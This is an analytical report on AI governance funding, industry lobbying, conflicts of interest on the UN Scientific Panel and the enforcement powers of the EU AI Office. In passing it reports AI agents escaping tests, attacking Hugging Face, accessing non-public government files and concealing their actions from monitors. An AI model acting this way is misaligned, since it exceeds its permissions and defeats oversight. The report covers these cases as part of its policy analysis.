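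McNeil's criticism of the Panel is less convincing. He treats the fund as the Panel's proposal and faults the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control. But Guterres proposed the fund, and the Panel wrote only that the fund "may help". The General Assembly also barred the Panel from telling governments what to do.

The obvious reply to McNeil is that only the companies have enough money. Guterres came close to making this argument in 2025, when he acknowledged the growing pressure on public budgets and pointed to the companies' large investments. AI companies raised $258.7 billion in venture capital that year, according to Khaleej Times. That is 86 times the fund's target.

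That reply is much stronger for data centres than for the fund. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, an average of nearly $3 billion a year. If donors thought AI important enough, they could therefore raise $3 billion for it without the technology companies. Guterres wanted governments and foundations to provide the core funding, with companies as an additional source. If governments and foundations contribute nothing, most of the fund's money may come from companies.

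Countries can also rely less on AI companies. In its November brief, the Scientific Panel described how countries could adapt open models at modest cost, using rented computing power and local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). A developer cannot take back an open-weight model once a country has downloaded it, though it also cannot stop people from misusing it. Three companies provide most of the world's cloud computing, so a country that rents computing power may still depend on one of them.

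Participants in Barbados proposed regional pools of the chips that run AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) similarly suggests that groups of countries pool computing power and expertise and agree on common evaluation methods. Sharing would make testing far more affordable for each country. If 20 countries jointly ran an institute a tenth the size of AISI, each would pay about $445,000 a year.

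Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants governments to have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She would make it a condition of buying the product, according to allAfrica. Asking for this costs almost nothing, but Barbados is a small customer, so it would probably need other countries to make the same demand.

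## Money and influence over the rule-makers

Technology companies can influence AI rules long before a regulator applies them. They lobby the governments that make the law, send staff to the committees that write technical standards, fund international bodies, and supply experts those bodies need. Much of this is cheap for them. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying the US government in 2025, slightly less than UN Secretary-General António Guterres requested to run the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) in 2026.

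The clearest evidence that lobbying works comes from California and the European Union, where outsiders can compare what companies asked for with what the law's drafters did next. Such a comparison is needed because spending money or taking part in meetings does not prove that a company changed a rule. The companies also have ties to the UN, but nobody appears to have shown that these ties altered a UN decision.

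### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

An international rule on AI takes effect through national governments, so a company that persuades its home government may not need to lobby the UN. The United States, for example, can veto a Security Council decision, stay out of a treaty, or sign one and never put it into law.

| Spender | Sum | Period or date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $26 million | 2025 | Lobbying the US federal government |
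| Anthropic | About $3 million | 2025 | Lobbying the US federal government |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | 2025 | Lobbying the US federal government |
| Technology industry | €151 million a year | Counted in October 2025 | Lobbying EU institutions |
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised | 2025 | US elections |
| Meta | $65 million | Reported in February 2026 | US state elections |
| Anthropic | $20 million | February 2026 | Gift to Public First Action |

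The American lobbying figures come from the companies' own disclosures. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated the European total by adding up entries in the EU's lobbying register. That total is about twice the UK AI Security Institute's yearly funding before October's increase.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its first backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national framework for AI and opposes many of the laws that states have proposed. In 2025 it raised 11 times CAISI's budget for 2026.

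These sums are only a rough guide to influence over AI policy. Meta also lobbies on privacy, competition and children's safety, and the European total covers the whole digital industry. But the lobbying figures leave out advertising and grants to think tanks. China, the other main host state, has no public register of lobbying, so there are no comparable figures for it.

The companies also disagree with one another. Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic, supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards and opposes Leading the Future. Adding the two groups' money together would give a large total for AI money in politics, but it would not show how much supports each side.

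### Seats on standards committees

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but a law can give them force. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an approved European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Whoever drafts the standard therefore helps decide what the law requires in practice, such as how thoroughly a company must test a system or what records it must keep.

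*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, found that 55 per cent of the 143 members of the committee writing European AI standards worked for companies or consultancies, and 9 per cent for civil society groups. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its count does not measure how much influence each group had on the committee. National standards bodies vote on the finished text, and the European Commission can decline to give it legal effect. But people who join only for the vote have less say than those who spent two years on the drafts.

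A company can become a full member of the ITU's standards sector for 31,800 Swiss francs (roughly $40,000) a year. Sending one person to two meetings a year, and having them spend a quarter of their time on the work, would bring the annual total to a little under $100,000 at UN rates for travel and staff, which is what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invest in about four seconds.

A government does not pay the company fee, because its country is already a member of the ITU, but it would still spend around $56,000 on the same travel and staff time. A large company can afford to assign several people to the work and follow far more of it than a small ministry can.

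The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the people to write their own, so a company's draft can shape rules in countries that never sent an expert to the meetings. Member states have the final say on ITU standards with regulatory consequences, but this protects only the states that can follow how the standards are developed.

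### Company leaders and donors at the UN

The ITU also runs the AI for Good Global Commission, which it launched in July 2026. Its more than 40 founding members include people from Anthropic, Amazon, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Stokel-Walker. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, chairs it with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, Common Dreams reports. The commission's aims include expanding AI infrastructure, using AI in health, education and disaster response, and ensuring trust and safety.

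Several members would profit from the first of those aims. Nvidia sells the chips that new data centres need, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power. But the Commission writes no binding rules, and membership does not itself give the ITU money. The ITU does sell sponsorship of its AI for Good summit, where the Commission met. The main benefit to the companies is probably access to ministers and a chance to present faster adoption of AI as a shared goal.

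The UN may have needed little persuading. McNeil traced its statements on AI since 2019 and found that it had consistently treated adoption as necessary for development and favoured private investment, starting years before the Commission existed. This could reflect earlier lobbying, but many developing countries also want the investment.

The Scientific Panel's preliminary report names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on the fortune of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from gifts in kind. The General Assembly had required voluntary contributions to be public. Naming the donors partly meets this requirement, but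 readers cannot tell whether the Omidyar fund paid for a small share of the Panel's work or most of it.

Tucker and colleagues say this is "not evidence of capture". They recommend that donors pay into a common pool, so that no one donor's money supports a particular piece of work. They also want a firm separation between the Panel's scientists and its secretariat, which they say sits within ODET, an office with its own policy aims. The ITU also lends staff to the secretariat, so it both hosts a commission of company leaders and helps support the body that assesses their products.

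### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

In February 2026, Guterres said his nominees to the UN's AI panel would be "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to the United Nations transcript. Four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies, as Tony Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He adds that critics have accused some of those companies of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees.

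At least eight members of the Panel, a fifth of the total, have posts at companies, according to the short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse works for Microsoft, Joëlle Barral for Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel for Meta and Silvio Savarese for Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov has a post at the Russian bank Sberbank, Román Orús at Multiverse Computing, Tuka Alhanai at Ghamut and Awa Bousso Dramé at CoastGIS. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

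Guterres's statement can be true in a narrow sense, since members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their employers, but those employers still pay their salaries. The Assembly's limit of two members per affiliation does not help much either, because it stops one company from filling the Panel but allows one employee each from many companies.

Governments have interests in the Panel as well. The General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, the United Nations reported, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States opposed the Panel altogether. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

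States could have kept company employees off the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had advised choosing experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Similarly, the European Commission (2025) says experts on the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act should be independent of any AI provider. The drawback is that such a panel has nobody who currently works on the systems it assesses.

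Even if a panel strictly bans AI company employees, its members can still have indirect ties to the companies. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence enforcers, and that the European Commission cannot manage the resulting conflicts of interest. The claim about the Commission seems too pessimistic, since a panel can at least ask members who pays for their research and exclude them from some decisions. But a list of members' employers is not enough to identify these conflicts.

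### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September 2026, the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation into such indirect ties. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) claims that the Panel has close ties to donors who also financed the AI companies it has assessed, and reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in reply.

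The UN's public list of members cannot settle the claim, because it includes their jobs and achievements but not their financial interests or research funders. Other public records do show ties of this kind. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's Co-Chair, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. It began in 2025 with nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

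Company money may also reach Bengio's organisation, LawZero, through the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI safe. The project had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners by February 2026, and it awarded LawZero up to £697,756, according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026). The grant covers staff and overheads and is not a payment to Bengio. He sits on the project's advisory board, but the British government says the board has no role in choosing who gets grants.

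These ties are a reason to ask questions, but they are weak evidence of bias. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy have also funded a lot of work on the dangers of AI, some of it very critical of the companies. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might want a mild report on Anthropic, a harsh one on its rivals, or strict rules for everyone, so it is hard to say which findings would serve that donor's interests.

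A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to favour one outcome, but it is not in itself misconduct, and a body can deal with it openly. Kahl says the UN assessed the members' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal, where a member takes no part in a decision. The UN could therefore acknowledge conflicts without admitting that they had affected the Panel's work. Tucker and colleagues note that the preliminary report contained no individual declarations, so the public still cannot check the UN's assessment.

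Other scientific bodies vary widely in how they disclose their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization, which relies heavily on donors, discloses interests before meetings and in reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee. Publishing them would cost the UN almost nothing, though some candidates might refuse to serve.

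At the IPCC, a meeting of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest. Richer countries opposed giving governments a similar role in the UN Panel because they feared political interference, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. States widely agreed that the Panel should be independent of big technology companies, but they settled for a vague resolution that did not say how the Panel would set its procedures, which left the gap in its rules.

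### What the Panel has published

Company ties do not appear to have softened the Panel's September brief on the Hugging Face attack. The brief, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), found that OpenAI's incident involved a failure of basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were falling behind the models' abilities. It also warned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. That warning extends to OpenAI's competitors, which train their agents in similar ways.

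Influence may be easier to find in the Panel's choice of subjects. Tucker and colleagues observe that the preliminary report gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they object that the Panel did not explain how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether it judged these risks the most serious or wrote about what its members knew best.

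Companies may also influence the Panel through the evidence it relies on. Its preliminary report warned about developers assessing their own systems, yet the benchmark scores and forecasts it used came largely from developers or groups close to them. Publishing members' declarations would not solve this problem, and even a panel of only independent academics would face it, because companies hold most of the data. More testing by public institutes would help, as would stating clearly in each report who produced the evidence.

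### Company heads at the Security Council

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council at its meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. Bengio was the only speaker from outside industry and government. An opinion article in IPS Journal objects that nobody from civil society spoke and that only member states' representatives spoke for the Global South. It says the Council could have invited the Panel's other Co-Chair, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

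The article argues that the meeting focused on the technology and how to fix it, and neglected jobs, inequality and the power of large companies. It says the meeting should also have considered a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries that included mandatory risk assessments before release. Different speakers might well have spent more time on these subjects.

The Council, not the companies, chose the speakers, and its responsibility for peace and security partly explains the narrow agenda. It also adopted no rule, so there was none for the companies to weaken. The meeting shows whom governments wanted to hear from, and it gave two chief executives a platform that almost no critic of their companies had.

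### When a text changed after lobbying

A list of meetings is not enough to show that a company changed a rule. Under the demanding standard set out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013), a critic has to say what the public interest required, show that the policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to cause that shift.

California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, is one of the best documented cases of an AI company influencing legislation. In July 2024 Anthropic sent the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, a list of changes it wanted, and he accepted several in August. The amended bill no longer created a state agency for frontier models or let the attorney general sue a company for negligent safety practices before they had caused serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it.

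Anthropic influenced the text. Whether this was capture depends on what the public interest required. Anthropic argued that the state did not yet know enough to dictate safety practices in detail, and that liability after a disaster would give companies a strong reason to be careful. Critics could reply that a fine paid after a disaster comes too late. Both positions are defensible, but the changes reduced the state's power over companies like Anthropic.

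The EU case is less clear. Perrigo reported in TIME in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022, arguing that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat such systems as inherently high-risk. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same outcome, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI contributed. The final Act still imposed separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most powerful models.

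An early draft of the UN resolution on the Scientific Panel required candidates to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, welcomed the requirement (ICC, 2025), and the final resolution kept a duty to disclose. Business did not ask for a weaker rule on this point or get one, but this is far from showing that it had no influence on the resolution.

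Companies may also have little reason to lobby over UN texts that cannot bind them. If so, the lack of a documented change reflects the UN's weak powers more than its resistance to pressure. A treaty with inspections and penalties would give companies far more reason to lobby.

### Company knowledge and calls for binding rules

Regulators cannot simply exclude the companies, which hold much of the knowledge about AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand", IPS Journal reports. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that the companies have far more expertise than the governments and international bodies that are supposed to oversee them. The United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific bodies draw on private-sector knowledge in ways that avoid conflicts of interest.

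Company staff could serve as witnesses who submit data, answer questions and correct technical mistakes, while people without a stake in the result write the conclusions. The UN Panel instead has company employees among its authors. Four or even eight employees cannot outvote the other members, but they may have disproportionate influence on technical questions that few of their colleagues can judge.

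Some companies also asked for more regulation in 2026, which does not fit the idea that firms only use their money to weaken rules. Amodei called for slower development until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but added little detail, according to Stokel-Walker. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Company leaders have also suggested international agencies.

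AI companies that call for regulation may well mean it, since a company that wants to spend more on safety has good reason to want its competitors to do the same. But binding rules can also suit the largest developers, who can afford to comply more easily than new rivals can, and a weak national law may protect them from stricter state laws. General support for regulation is therefore weak evidence, and a company's position on a specific clause, such as who may inspect its models or when a regulator can stop a release, is more useful. In its letter on SB 1047, for example, Anthropic told legislators exactly which powers it did not want the state to have.

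## What enforcement costs

A rule on frontier AI changes a company's behaviour only if the company expects to lose by breaking it. Someone therefore has to find the breach, prove it and impose a penalty that the courts will uphold. The EU is the nearest working example of an international body with this job. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to fine AI companies on 2 August 2026. By the end of November it had sent two rounds of questions and had apparently fined nobody.

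### From a breach to a final judgment

A regulator has to detect a possible breach, investigate it, prove it, punish the company and then defend the decision on appeal, which can take years. In the Google Shopping case, the European Commission found that Google had put its own price-comparison service at the top of its search results and pushed competitors' services down. It fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017, and the EU's highest court dismissed Google's last appeal more than seven years later, in September 2024.

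| Step | Staff | Legal power | Google Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | People to test products and follow up reports | A duty on companies to report problems | Competitors complained from 2009 |
| Investigate | Technical experts and case handlers | A right to documents and access | November 2010 to April 2015 |
| Prove | Lawyers and experts to answer the company's defence | Authority to rule that the company broke the law | April 2015 to June 2017 |
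| Punish | Lawyers and economists to set the penalty | Authority to fine the company or restrict its product | June 2017 |
| Survive an appeal | Lawyers who can argue the case in court | Courts whose judgments bind the company | September 2017 to September 2024 |

The Commission took six and a half years to reach a decision, and the appeals took another seven. Part of the delay came from failed negotiations over changes that Google offered to make. The Commission finally won, but that did not settle the wider problem. In September 2026 Google was again changing its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

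The Commission can also lose in court. It fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, but an EU court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Commission later imposed a smaller one.

AI cases may go faster than the Google case, in which the Commission had to show that the company dominated a market and that its conduct harmed competition. Some duties in the EU's AI Act, such as publishing a summary of a model's training data, are much easier to check. But whether a company has done enough to keep control of a model is a matter of judgement, and will probably lead to the kind of expert dispute that makes competition cases slow. A developer that releases a model every four months would release about 20 in the time the Commission took to fine Google.

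A slow regulator can also miss the deadline for imposing a fine. Rijo (2026) describes draft rules in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that give the Commission five years to impose one. Certain investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. The draft covers some AI systems that the AI Office supervises, including those a company builds on its own model, but not the underlying models. It also sets out how companies may see the evidence against them, in some cases only through outside advisers. These safeguards take staff time, but a court might overturn a fine imposed without them.

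### The AI Office's powers

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers over companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks:

- The AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act.
- If the answers are not enough, or if the EU's own panel of 60 independent experts raises an alert, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. The company has to give access, which can include the source code.
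- It can require the company to reduce a risk under Article 93 and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

These powers are backed by fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet at more than €9 billion.

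The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Refusing a request for information is a punishable breach in itself, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. This puts the AI Office in a much stronger position than AISI, which tests models by agreement.

The European Commission would rather start with technical talks than with a fine, and its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls such talks with companies the "first tool of choice". A company can also offer commitments, and the Commission can close the matter by making them legally binding. This could avoid years in court if the commitments are specific enough to check.

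The Act may have a gap in its coverage of frontier AI. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, which could exclude the attack on Hugging Face because it happened during a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing, but considers that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. A company facing a large fine would almost certainly challenge that reading in court.

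### Staff and budget

Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office had more than 140 staff before its new powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Many of the others do work unrelated to enforcement, so a count of the relevant units is more useful. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) counts 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to those units in 2027.

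That would bring the total to about 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units. The campaign group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Both numbers are informed guesses, because nobody has yet completed a case under these rules.

The EU AI Office's budget is harder to establish. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written around September 2025, gives €46.5 million ($55 million) without specifying the period. That is less than half of the £100 million with which AISI started. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invest €46.5 million in about 40 minutes.

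The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that gave the AI Office more AI systems to supervise, is a better guide to the cost of enforcement. It estimates that the extra work would take 53 full-time staff, 38 of them new, and cost €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. The 2027 figure is about €146,000 a person, including other costs such as technical support. At that rate, the 71 people in the two units cost around €10 million a year, and 40 more would cost just under €6 million.

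Recruiting those people may be harder than paying for them. Transformer reports that the AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn over a million dollars. Applicants had to be EU citizens, and hiring took months, so some took other jobs while they waited. At least two of the office's staff left for AISI in 2025.

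The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment. These would let it check a company's claims without relying on the company's tests, but they will need technical staff from the same small pool.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its powers within a month of receiving them. It sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives the date as 29 August, perhaps because the Commission made the requests public that weekend. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes them as legally binding.

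Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. One set covered how companies secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and covered how they complied with copyright law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

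On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions while it was still analysing their first answers. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but more questions were needed because the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

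A duty to report is of little use when the company has not noticed the incident, and a fine for failing to report does not help much either. The AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

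Some ways of detecting breaches are cheap. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on their models. One well-placed employee may tell the office more than months of testing. The office still needs people who can judge whether a tip is right and gather evidence to support it.

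Virkkunen said that formal investigations were possible. Uuk reports that several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers signed an open letter asking the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about their computing use and test results, since the Act's strictest duties depend on these declarations.

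### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning about deterrence in 1968. Suppose a company gains G by breaking a rule, and the probability that a regulator catches it and imposes a fine F is p. The company then pays p × F on average, so the fine deters the breach only if p × F is greater than G.

The AI Office could fine a hypothetical company with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million. The company's new model will bring in another $2 billion a year, or about $38 million a week. If the company skips four weeks of legally required safety tests, it gains roughly $150 million, treating all the extra sales as profit. The maximum fine deters it only if p, the probability of being fined, is above 25 per cent, so that p × $600 million is more than $150 million.

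The regulator has to succeed at every step, so p is the product of several probabilities. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the breach, a 60 per cent chance of then proving it, and an 80 per cent chance of winning the appeal. Then p is 24 per cent, the expected fine is $144 million, and the company gains an average of $6 million by skipping the tests.

If the regulator hires more people and its chance of detecting the breach rises to 70 per cent, p becomes about 34 per cent. The expected fine is then $202 million, and the company is better off running the tests. A regulator's budget works mainly by raising p.

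In the same calculation, raising the chance of detection from 50 to 60 per cent would bring p to 28.8 per cent, while adding ten points to the chance of winning the appeal would bring it only to 27 per cent. If detection is the AI Office's weakest step, as Virkkunen's account suggests, extra staff would probably help most there.

A larger budget cannot raise F above the legal limit. If the invented company could launch its model 16 weeks early, it would gain about $615 million. That is more than the maximum fine, so the breach would be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught. A higher limit would change this. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover. At that rate the company could be fined $1.2 billion, enough to deter the early launch if p were above 51 per cent.

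Regulators also don't always impose the maximum fine. The Google Shopping fine was about 3 per cent of Alphabet's turnover in the year before the decision. But in July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million, less than 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's turnover, under the Digital Markets Act, another EU law on large platforms. If the invented company expected a fine of 0.3 per cent, or $60 million, skipping four weeks of tests would be profitable at any value of p.

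Delay also weakens a fine. A company that earns 8 per cent a year on its money can set aside $350 million today to pay a $600 million fine in seven years. To deter the $150 million breach, p would then have to be 43 per cent. This assumes that turnover stays the same. The maximum fine depends on turnover in the year before the fine, so for a company growing as fast as the leading AI developers, the maximum might grow faster than the savings.

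The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market may deter more than any fine. If the invented company made a fifth of its sales in the EU, losing that market for three months would cost it $1 billion. But European businesses that relied on the model would lose it too, so the company might doubt that the Commission would withdraw it. For AI systems such as a company's own chatbot, the AI Office can also impose periodic penalties, which add up until the company complies.

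Companies have other reasons to obey the law, including their reputation, lawsuits and the views of their own staff. They also rarely know p or G precisely. The condition is therefore a poor predictor of what a particular company will do, but it separates the problems that a bigger budget can solve from those that need a change in the law.

### What the UN would need

The UN cannot fine AI companies, so in its case F is zero and raising p achieves nothing by itself. It also has no inspectors with a right to enter these companies and no court to prosecute them in. Its main court, the International Court of Justice, decides disputes between states. Even if donors gave the UN a budget as large as the AI Office's, it could do no more than hire people to detect breaches and investigate them from public evidence.

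An international institution would then need states to punish the company, voluntarily or under a treaty. Singapore has proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards, but Biometric Update points out that a convention would leave open whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers. If national governments enforced the rules, p would depend on each country's staff and courts.

The Security Council has stronger powers. It has ordered all states to freeze the assets of named companies, including North Korean arms traders, and in principle it could do the same to an AI company that threatened international peace. National officials and banks would have to carry out the order. The United States and China could each veto such an order to protect their own companies. Chatham House argues that the UN generally cannot override the political will of states on technology.

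The UN could still make other regulators more effective. An AI agent that escapes from a test in California can reach computers anywhere. In September 2026, for example, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics website. If governments agreed to report such incidents to a small UN office, it could pass the reports to regulators that can impose fines. Regulators in Brussels would then be more likely to detect incidents, at little cost to the UN.

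## Whether money is the main limit

A small budget cannot be the whole reason the UN has so little control over AI, because some international bodies govern very large industries with very little money. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, has a 2026 budget of CAD 120.1 million, or about $86 million. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invest that much in about an hour, and Britain spends slightly more each year on its AI Security Institute (AISI). Yet aircraft from nearly every country fly under ICAO's safety standards, and airlines carry 5 billion passengers a year.

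### Small bodies and large industries

According to ICAO's *Budget of the Organization 2026–2027–2028* (2025), the agency has 566.5 staff, who account for 83.4 per cent of its spending. Governments also give it money, lend it staff and provide free premises, together worth about CAD 53 million a year. Including this help, ICAO costs less than three US cents a passenger.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets rules for merchant ships, is smaller still. Its budget for 2026 is £43.4 million, according to IMO's *Council, 135th session (C 135), 19 to 21 November, 2025* (2025), and Cyprus Mail's *WISTA International engages at IMO assembly as global maritime strategy reshaped* (2025) confirms that members approved the two-year budget. It plans to have 270 regular posts, according to IMO's *Council, 134th session (C 134), 7 to 11 July 2025* (2025). Members had paid 97 per cent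 of their 2025 dues by the end of October, when the UN Secretariat was severely short of cash. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Secretariat, because the IMO charges members largely by the size of their fleets and so depends much less on the United States.

Two other bodies send out their own inspectors. The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for verification. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Dividing the 2026 verification budget by that number of activities gives at most about €57,000 per activity. In 2023, IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days at such sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

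The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that its members have destroyed their chemical weapons and are not making new ones. Its 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and it plans 210 inspections of chemical plants (OPCW, 2025). Even if those inspections used all the verification money, they would cost less than €160,000 each on average.

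The IPCC, which reports on climate science, is the closest model for the UN's Scientific Panel on AI. Volunteer scientists write the IPCC's reports with support from a small secretariat. The IPCC (2026) expects to spend CHF 8.8 million in 2026.

| Body | Budget for 2026 | Staff | Industry or task | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €442.1 million ($520 million) | About 2,500 | Nuclear material in 190 states | The IAEA inspects and reports; the Security Council and states act |
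| OPCW | €82.9 million ($98 million) | About 500 | Chemical weapons and industry in 193 states | The OPCW inspects; states and the Security Council act |
| ICAO | CAD 120.1 million ($86 million) | 566.5 | Air travel, with 5 billion passengers a year | National aviation authorities |
| IMO | £43.4 million ($58 million) | 270 | Merchant shipping, which carries most world trade | States where ships register, and states whose ports they visit |
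| IPCC | CHF 8.8 million ($11 million) | Small secretariat | Climate research | Nobody, since it makes no rules |

Together these five bodies have less than $800 million a year, under a quarter of the UN's regular budget. The dollar figures are approximate.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has even less formal power. It has no treaty behind it and cannot fine a bank. Its members send experts to review one another's laws, and it publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion, which makes business harder and gives the governments a reason to strengthen their controls.

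### How delegated enforcement works

ICAO and the IMO can be small because they leave the expensive work to their members. In aviation, governments agree on a standard at ICAO and write it into their own law. A national authority, funded by taxes or fees, then inspects aircraft, licenses pilots and punishes airlines. ICAO audits the national authorities but does not inspect every airline itself. Regulating aviation therefore costs far more than ICAO's budget. The US Federal Aviation Administration alone spends over $1 billion a year on its safety staff, more than ten times that budget.

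States have a strong reason to uphold international aviation and shipping standards. Other countries might refuse to let a state's airlines land if it ignored the standards, and a port can detain an unsafe ship. AI has no such natural checkpoint, because users can reach foreign models over the internet. The EU has created one by law, giving its AI Office the power to order a model off the European market.

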